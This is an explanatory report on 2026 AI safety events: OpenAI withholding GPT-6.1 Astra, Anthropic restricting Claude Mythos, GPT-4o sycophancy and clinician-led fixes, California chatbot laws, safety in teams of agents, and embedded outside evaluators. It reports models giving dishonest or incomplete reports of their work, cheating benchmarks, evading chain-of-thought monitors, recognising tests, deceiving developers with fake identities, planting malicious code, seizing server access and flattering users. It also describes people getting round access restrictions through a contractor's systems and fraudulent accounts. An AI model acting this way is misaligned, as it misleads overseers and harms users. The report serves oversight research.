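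The model's faults were also closely tied to its usefulness, since an agent that doesn't give up easily may also fail to stop when it should. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic blamed persistence for most of its own models' unintended actions on real websites.

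There is little public evidence for the decision. OpenAI confirmed it and gave general reasons through Jain, whose interview with the Journal provides the fuller description. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays the Journal's report that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Outsiders would need to know the tests, the scores and the pass mark to judge how badly the model failed.

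OpenAI probably gave GPT-6.1 Astra many of the same tests as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, since Jain compared the two models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's September 3 report on the earlier model's abilities, risks and safeguards, covers whether the model obeyed warnings, whether it deceived users about coding work, and how it behaved when its search tool was broken. For another test, OpenAI placed a honeypot, a deliberately tempting target, in difficult ExploitGym problems after agents had cheated on that benchmark.

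The extent of the decision was somewhat unclear, as the Journal wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, while Beaumont's report for the Associated Press called it a delay. OpenAI gave up this version but kept much of the work behind it. Jackson (2026) explains in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. A base model is the product of the long initial training on text and other data. Later training shapes how the model behaves, and a developer can redo it without repeating the initial training.

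### What the decision cost, and who could have forced it

Withholding the model hurt OpenAI commercially. It cancelled the launch the day before DevDay, its event for software developers, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a publicity stunt. The more cynical explanation is still possible, because announcing a model too dangerous to release attracts attention, and OpenAI had a reason to look responsible the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

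The cancellation is good evidence that an alignment audit can stop a release, but weaker evidence that audits will do so regularly, because the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI two months earlier and journalists were watching closely. Zeff described the cancellation as rare for a major developer. OpenAI also caught this problem before release, whereas in 2025 it had to withdraw a flattering GPT-4o update that was already out.

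Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have forced the decision. Jackson gives the company credit for it but thinks no private company should make such decisions, because the developer with the best model on the market earns the most. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may not. Jackson wants a regulatory framework in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

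The US government had already influenced one release without such a framework. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. GPT-5.6 Sol was public by the time of the Hugging Face attack in July. A request like this can delay a release for a short time, but a company does not necessarily break the law by refusing it.

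Cancelling a launch also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while it is used inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after a model reaches users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

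OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both went straight to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers. On a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

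The safety results were much less impressive. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

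OpenAI had therefore dropped GPT-6.1 partly for dishonest reports about its actions, then released GPT-6.2, whose reports were less complete than those of the model it replaced. The second fault may be much less serious, since failing to mention a missing file is not as bad as inventing a test result. But OpenAI has described GPT-6.1's failure only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check how much better GPT-6.2 is.

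The comparison also suggests that OpenAI judges a new model largely against the last one. This is practical because withholding a model that is no worse than the one already on sale adds little safety, but it does not show that either model is safe. In simulations, the UK's AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson's account of the findings, the model used fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects in these tests.

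Even a constant rate of misbehaviour causes more harm as people use agents more. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground even when the scores stay the same, because the challenge grows and evaluations become more misleading.

OpenAI relies on other protections to make up some of the difference. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published the day after the launch, describes layers of protection at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is consistent with that, although seven weeks is a short delay.

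### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for hacking.

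An attacker who finds a software flaw still has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this with known flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to control. It was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take control of a well-defended one.

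Vulnerability research helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

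According to the Claude Mythos system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to restrict the model, so the restriction was voluntary.

Defenders gained a good deal from the early access. Mozilla reported in April that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 fixes from an earlier search with Opus 4.6. Anyone who updated Firefox benefited from these fixes.

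Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. A person has to confirm each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have more work to do when models get better at finding bugs.

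Anthropic described the restriction as temporary. It planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had suitable safeguards, which it would first test on a less capable model. Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, blocked requests that looked like dangerous hacking, and Anthropic invited security professionals to apply for an exemption. The company moved from selecting a small group of users to giving the public access while restricting particular uses. By November its strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2, introduced alongside Claude Mythos 5.2.

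### How verified access works

OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026 and expanded in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The company lets people apply and checks who they are, rather than relying mainly on a list of chosen partners. Approved users get fewer refusals, and those with the highest level of approval can use models that OpenAI has trained to be more permissive about security work.

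A programme of this kind usually has five parts:

1. **Identity checks:** An individual proves who they are, for example with a government document. A company may vouch for its whole security team.
2. **Approved uses:** The user agrees to limits. Testing one's own network is acceptable, but stealing data or attacking a system without its owner's permission is not.
3. **Classifiers:** Automated filters examine requests and answers. They can block a request, send it to a weaker model or allow it because the user has approval.
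4. **Logging:** The developer keeps records so that it can look for patterns that no single request would reveal.
5. **Account removal:** If the records show abuse, the developer closes the account and may look for others that belong to the same person.

A user's identity matters because a classifier often cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker. Both may ask a model to find a weakness in code and prove that it is real, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also obstructs defenders. The developer has a much better reason to allow the request if it knows that the user is on the security team of the company that wrote the code.

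Identity checks cannot show what somebody will do after approval. A real security consultant may be dishonest, or a criminal may steal the consultant's password. Logging is therefore important, but some customers want the AI company to guarantee that it will keep no record of their data. OpenAI has warned that it may limit its most permissive models in such cases, because it would struggle to notice abuse.

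These steps do little about a misaligned agent, which the developer also has to confine to a sandbox and monitor.

OpenAI now offers the public models that are very capable at hacking, with safeguards of this general kind. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. The GPT-6.2 system card puts both new models at that level and describes their safeguards as OpenAI's strongest yet. Seven months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, ordinary ChatGPT subscribers could use a model that OpenAI placed in its top category for hacking. The companies use different tests, so the models may not be equally dangerous, but much now depends on the filters.

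The filters are imperfect. Mowshowitz notes that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), so OpenAI had to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests. The change only partly solved the problem.

### How people get round the restrictions

Bloomberg reported in April that a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group reportedly wanted to try the model, not to attack anyone, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could have used the same route. Every organisation with access adds employees, contractors and passwords that the developer does not control.

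Public models are easier to access dishonestly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Some used commercial services that resell access through large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic closed. Distillation weakens a restriction because people use the model without permission and then build another that the original developer cannot control. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2.

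Criminals use similar services. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. AI made known attack methods faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

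This finding weakens the case for access controls, because the attackers had found ways round them, but it doesn't show that the controls are useless. An attacker who has to use a weaker model or buy stolen access has fewer options and higher costs, and nobody can count the attacks that restrictions prevented. The finding also suggests that most organisations would gain more from installing updates promptly than from access to the best model.

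The gap between restricted and open models may also be smaller than it looks for some tasks. In April the security company Aisle gave several small, cheap models the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found its best-known flaws. All eight models tested on one flaw, including open-weight ones, recognised it. Their task was much easier because Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, which Mythos had to find among many thousands of lines. Still, an attacker can write software that divides a large program into small pieces and has a cheap model check each one.

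### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model does little to stop attackers once an open-weight model reaches the same ability. Estimates of how long this takes depend on the measure. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months on several benchmarks. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. It later estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

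A reasonable estimate is therefore three to seven months, with up to a year possible. Open models would then catch up with Mythos Preview between July and November 2026, or by the following spring at the latest. The estimate is rough because these lags describe general ability. Open models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse on long hacking tasks, or their developers may concentrate on hacking and catch up sooner.

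The value of the delay depends on how quickly people repair their systems. Suppose that the share of systems with a known flaw halves every *h* months. After a delay of *t* months, the share still vulnerable is:

2^(−*t*/*h*)

If half the unrepaired systems receive the repair each month, a three-month delay leaves 12.5% of systems vulnerable. The table shows the results for other cases.

| Time for half the systems to receive the repair | After 3 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
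|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 45% | 25% |

Browsers update automatically, about as fast as the first row or faster. Hospital equipment and industrial machinery may be slower than the last row, because owners often have to shut them down to update them and some manufacturers no longer supply fixes. A few months of restricted access can therefore protect most people's browsers but do little for a water plant.

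The calculation also assumes that defenders find the flaw on the first day and that attackers learn nothing until the delay ends. But attackers can compare the code before and after each published repair to work out what was wrong. A restriction helps most if defenders use the time to speed up repairs in general, which will still be useful when the next model arrives.

### Who gets protected

Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies. One justification is that billions of people use their software, so a repair at Apple or Microsoft protects far more people than one at a small company. The Linux Foundation and the donations extended some help to open-source projects. Anthropic also had to keep the group small if it wanted to monitor how members used the model and prevent leaks.

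But restricted access benefits some organisations more than others. A local hospital gains from a safer operating system, but the flaws in its specialist records software remain until somebody with access decides to look for them. Smaller security companies must compete with partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could use the better tool first. Foreign governments and companies have even less influence over an American developer's choices. Anthropic may have chosen its partners well, but it also sells AI to large companies, and the organisations it admits may become valuable customers.

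OpenAI made a version of this objection when it expanded its own programme in April. It argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that objective criteria such as verified identity would give many more people access. This approach is fairer to a small hospital or an independent researcher. It also lets in more people who might abuse the model or lose their passwords, so OpenAI has to depend more on its classifiers and logs. OpenAI still writes the criteria and reserves its most permissive models for the users it trusts most.

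Moving these decisions to government, as Jackson proposes for releases, would make them more accountable to the public, but officials would still have discretion. If they approved access customer by customer, they could favour large companies or political allies, just as a developer could. Whoever decides, people who are refused access need published criteria, a reason for the refusal and an independent appeal. Companies can publish criteria and give reasons voluntarily, but a binding appeal would require a law or an enforceable contract.

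## Clinicians and ChatGPT, social psychology and teams of AI agents

OpenAI could catch GPT-6.1 Astra giving dishonest reports because testers can compare a report with what the model did. Other failures are harder to recognise without the right training. If a chatbot tells a frightened user that his suspicions make sense, a programmer may think the answer is supportive, while a psychiatrist sees that it reinforces a delusion. Someone with the relevant expertise therefore has to define what counts as a bad answer before testers can measure how often a chatbot gives one.

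Two interdisciplinary projects used this kind of expertise. In 2025, clinicians helped improve ChatGPT after OpenAI released a model with a fault that its measurements had not detected. In 2026, researchers used an idea from social psychology to explain why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent.

### The update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

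The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. But this test was badly suited to finding sycophancy, because it measured users' approval, which the model had learned to win. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

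OpenAI says some expert testers found the model slightly "off" but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. A New York Times investigation, in the version Khaleej Times published as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives a somewhat different account. It reports that users were more likely to return daily to the new model, which staff called "HH", but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off. According to a summary by The Decoder, that team specifically found HH too sycophantic. In either account, OpenAI gave more weight to encouraging user data than to a warning from people who had tried the model.

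OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect a great many people.

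The testers raised their doubts early enough to prevent this, but nobody with authority acted on them. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise.

### How clinicians defined a bad answer

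In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. A week later the company published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a 120-day plan that included adding parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have done more to speed up and publicize it than to start it.

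OpenAI published the results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had focused on three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. For each, it wrote a detailed guide, or "taxonomy", describing the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the guides to train and score the model.

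More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal answers for the model to learn from. Others rated answers from different models, analysed them or advised on the approach. Their knowledge matters because a good answer often has to balance conflicting aims, such as sympathising with a user and correcting a false belief. In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model's answer acknowledges his fear but states that no outside force can do this, then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. It needs both parts because sympathy alone might strengthen the delusion, and he might end the conversation if the model only contradicted him.

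To measure the improvement, OpenAI estimated how often the model gave bad answers in real use, asked clinicians to rate answers in difficult conversations, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in bad answers, real use | Fall in bad answers, clinicians' ratings | Good answers, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
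| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These percentages are small, but 0.15% of 500 million users is 750,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially.

The columns also use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. The automated results are the most impressive and probably the least reliable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading and that OpenAI had built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model trained to correct those failures should do well on these tests, even if it has other weaknesses.

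Clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable in 71–77% of cases. That sounds fairly high, but two people who rated answers at random would also agree quite often. Researchers can correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI did not report the share of answers that clinicians rejected, so readers cannot tell how far the 71–77% agreement between them exceeds chance. If each clinician rejected half the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each rejected only 20%, chance agreement would rise to 68% and kappa would fall to between 0.09 and 0.28.

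Some disagreement among clinicians is inevitable. Two good psychiatrists may differ over how soon to mention a crisis line, though both would reject an answer that encouraged a delusion. But an automated score of 92% is less precise than it looks when clinicians give opposite verdicts on roughly a quarter of the answers they rate.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. This may matter more than the scores, because the clinicians' definitions can now influence models they did not see.

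### What other tests found

Independent tests have had more mixed results. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models using 2,160 generated crisis scenarios. GPT-5 did best, improving the situation in 86.7% of its responses, but its rate was only 76.4% at the first stage of a crisis, compared with 93.0% at the more severe fourth stage. An open statement of suicidal intent is easier to recognise than the beginnings of an unhealthy attachment, but a good answer may help most at the early stage. OpenAI has since worked on "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time.

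A newer model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5-mini on mental health conversations. Empathy hardly changed. On a ten-point scale, the score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.03 to 8.95, while the score for safe advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. In a scenario about panic attacks, the advice score fell by two points.

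Safety gains also do not necessarily last from one model to the next. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave harmful responses to test prompts about self-harm and suicide in 12% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 29%. The rate for Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, was 0.4%. Ash's maker has a commercial interest in the comparison with Ash, but that interest has less bearing on the differences between OpenAI's own models.

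Clinicians outside OpenAI have also found failures that a simple safety test might count as successes. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a study in which four licensed mental health professionals defined five behaviours that a good crisis response should include. Six leading models showed many of these behaviours, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. A model that gives a crisis number and then stops talking says nothing dangerous, but it may leave the person feeling dismissed.

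Automated judges make large tests practical, so researchers need to know whether the judges agree with clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared the ratings of four AI judges with those of three clinicians, who independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which model had produced it. OpenAI did not report whether its clinicians knew which model they were rating.

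All these tests score what the model writes, not what happens to the user. Someone may get an excellent answer and still never call the crisis line. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who use chatbots, points out that evaluations typically rely on simulated users or written scenarios. To measure welfare, researchers would have to follow real users over time, with their consent, and find out whether they got help. Until they do, fewer bad answers are good evidence that the model follows clinicians' advice, but only indirect evidence that users are safer.

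### Advice that OpenAI could ignore

A company can also use experts mainly to improve its reputation. In its announcement, OpenAI put its headline figure of 65–80% fewer bad answers next to the statement that it had worked with more than 170 experts. The figure came from OpenAI's own estimates of real use, though a reader could easily assume that the experts had measured it. The clinicians' ratings showed a smaller fall of 39–52%. OpenAI did publish both figures and the clinicians' disagreements, which a company interested only in publicity might have left out.

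OpenAI's dealings with a separate group of advisers give more reason for concern. On October 14, 2025, the company introduced a council of researchers. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. Hours later, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company's age detection system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults.

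In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay. The council may have influenced the decision, but it had no power to require a delay.

The clinicians had no veto either, but their work became part of the training and testing of each new model. A company can ignore a council's advice more easily than a failed test, because staff have seen the test result and the company may have promised to publish it. This makes the clinicians' work harder to dismiss as being just for show, although OpenAI still chose the experts, set their questions and decided which results could stop a launch.

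### What California requires

Courts and legislators can impose consequences that advisers cannot, although a lawsuit begins only after the harm. OpenAI faced five lawsuits by the time of the New York Times investigation, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The office of Buffy Wicks (2026), one of the California legislators who took up the Raine case, stated that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam Raine, far more often than he had.

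The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets duties in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI reported its results, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per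 violation, whichever is greater.

The law depends most directly on clinical work where it requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods". Programmers cannot meet this duty by counting alarming words, because people describe suicidal thoughts indirectly and also use alarming words in jokes or schoolwork. Operators could use evidence such as OpenAI's taxonomies and clinician-rated tests, though the law does not prescribe them. The law also binds companies that would never otherwise have consulted a clinician, and it gives users a way to enforce the duty.

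But the law sets no standard for the quality of an answer. A chatbot that gave a crisis number and ended the conversation might comply with the law but fail the mental health professionals' test. The annual count of referrals is also hard to interpret, since it could rise because more users are in distress, because detection has improved or because the chatbot has become oversensitive. Measuring distress also reduces users' privacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that operators may have to analyse conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health.

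According to Built In (2025), legislators had dropped outside audits from earlier drafts of the bill, and some safety advocates withdrew their support. A second law, SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, brings audits back for children's use of chatbots. Newsom signed it in September 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it.

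The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates legal duties that address several of the failures of 2025. From July 2027, an operator that lets children use its chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from flattering them excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging them from telling an adult about a health or safety concern. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and describe any experts it consulted when developing new tests. An update like that of April 2025 would probably count as a substantial change. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

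Adam's Law does not require operators to consult clinicians, and its ban on excessive flattery does not protect adults. It also repeals the specific protections for minors in SB 243, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the new law takes effect in January 2027 but that most of its duties begin that July. As written, some of the old protections will therefore lapse six months before the new ones start.

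Auditors must assess whether an operator has put specific senior staff in charge of its safeguards and given them real power. The same principle also matters when all the workers are AI agents.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Most students who believed they were the only listener quickly went for help, but far fewer did when they believed four others were listening. Each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else could, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

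In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens to AI agents. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

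They could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. They repeated this with five Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

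Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents missed about 17 more of 28 sepsis patients than a single agent running on the same model, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

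To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents kept to their assigned parts, and some that noticed harm ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Keeping to an assigned part can be sensible for one agent, since nobody wants a programmer to rewrite everyone else's work, but it leaves no agent responsible for the patients.

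The table shows each arrangement's improvement over an ordinary team, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that improvement disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
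| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The specification was a document in which the manager set out the safety goals before dividing the work. The specification did not lead agents to check more, so the researchers infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts. Using both measures was the most reliable approach, and each worked less consistently alone.

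The group chat helped some models, but its average gain was not statistically significant. Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap either, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system also failed. This result fits the psychology particularly well, because it is easy to leave a shared duty to others.

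The explanation has less support outside the sepsis task. In the news task, testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. A third set of experiments, on writing consulting proposals, showed a clear gap with Opus 4.1, and an independent ethics lead more than closed it. Another Claude model scored the proposals, so the result depends partly on how that model scored them.

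The sepsis result itself also calls for caution. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it recorded, although it had to quote evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign teams to test their programs, so teams that tested more may have differed in other ways. The safety score counts only missed cases, so a program that treated all 100 patients, at $4,000 each, would get a perfect score despite treating 72 of them unnecessarily. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital would need doctors to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

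Still, appointing a safety lead is an easy precaution for a company that runs teams of agents. OpenAI took a similar step for people after the Hugging Face attack, when it began writing a protocol to specify which of its staff can stop a test.

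## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily agreed to let evaluators from other organisations work inside the company. Both kept some control over what the evaluators could see and publish. Finding what a company has overlooked requires access to material that companies rarely show outsiders. It also requires more freedom than the clinicians had when they helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT, since OpenAI chose them and set their questions.

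### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined areas including deception, hacking and the model's ability to work independently for long periods. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that these evaluators still lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

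More time would not solve the whole problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. A misaligned model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, evaluation awareness can make the test results misleading.

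The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first two points. On June 26, 2026, the nonprofit METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Updates*. Within about a day of that, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests took administrator rights on an internal server. No pre-release evaluation would have covered the main model in the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Testing a model also could not have shown that staff would see an alarm and let the agents continue.

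AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Evaluators would test a model when it overtook the previous best during training, and again after release if the developer connected it to new tools or outside research made it more capable. This would catch more problems, but to choose the right moment, evaluators would need to know what was happening inside the company.

### What each kind of access adds

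| Access to | What an evaluator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | See how behaviour changes with the prompt | Why the model behaves that way |
| Written reasoning | Look for plans and suspicions of being tested | Thinking the model does not write down |
| Weights and activations | Look for internal signs of deception or test awareness | What in training caused the behaviour |
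| Records of training and internal use | Find rewards for bad behaviour, and incidents in real work | What staff knew and why they acted as they did |
| Staff | Ask about decisions and find out which records matter | What staff do not know or will not say |

Apollo Research has long argued that evaluators should be able to do more than query a model. Its *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) called for broader access so that evaluators could understand why a model behaves as it does. By May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) had added evaluation awareness as a reason.

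Training records can show things that querying the finished model would never reveal. For example, someone who only queried the main model in the Hugging Face attack might have learned that it broke into other systems, but not that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

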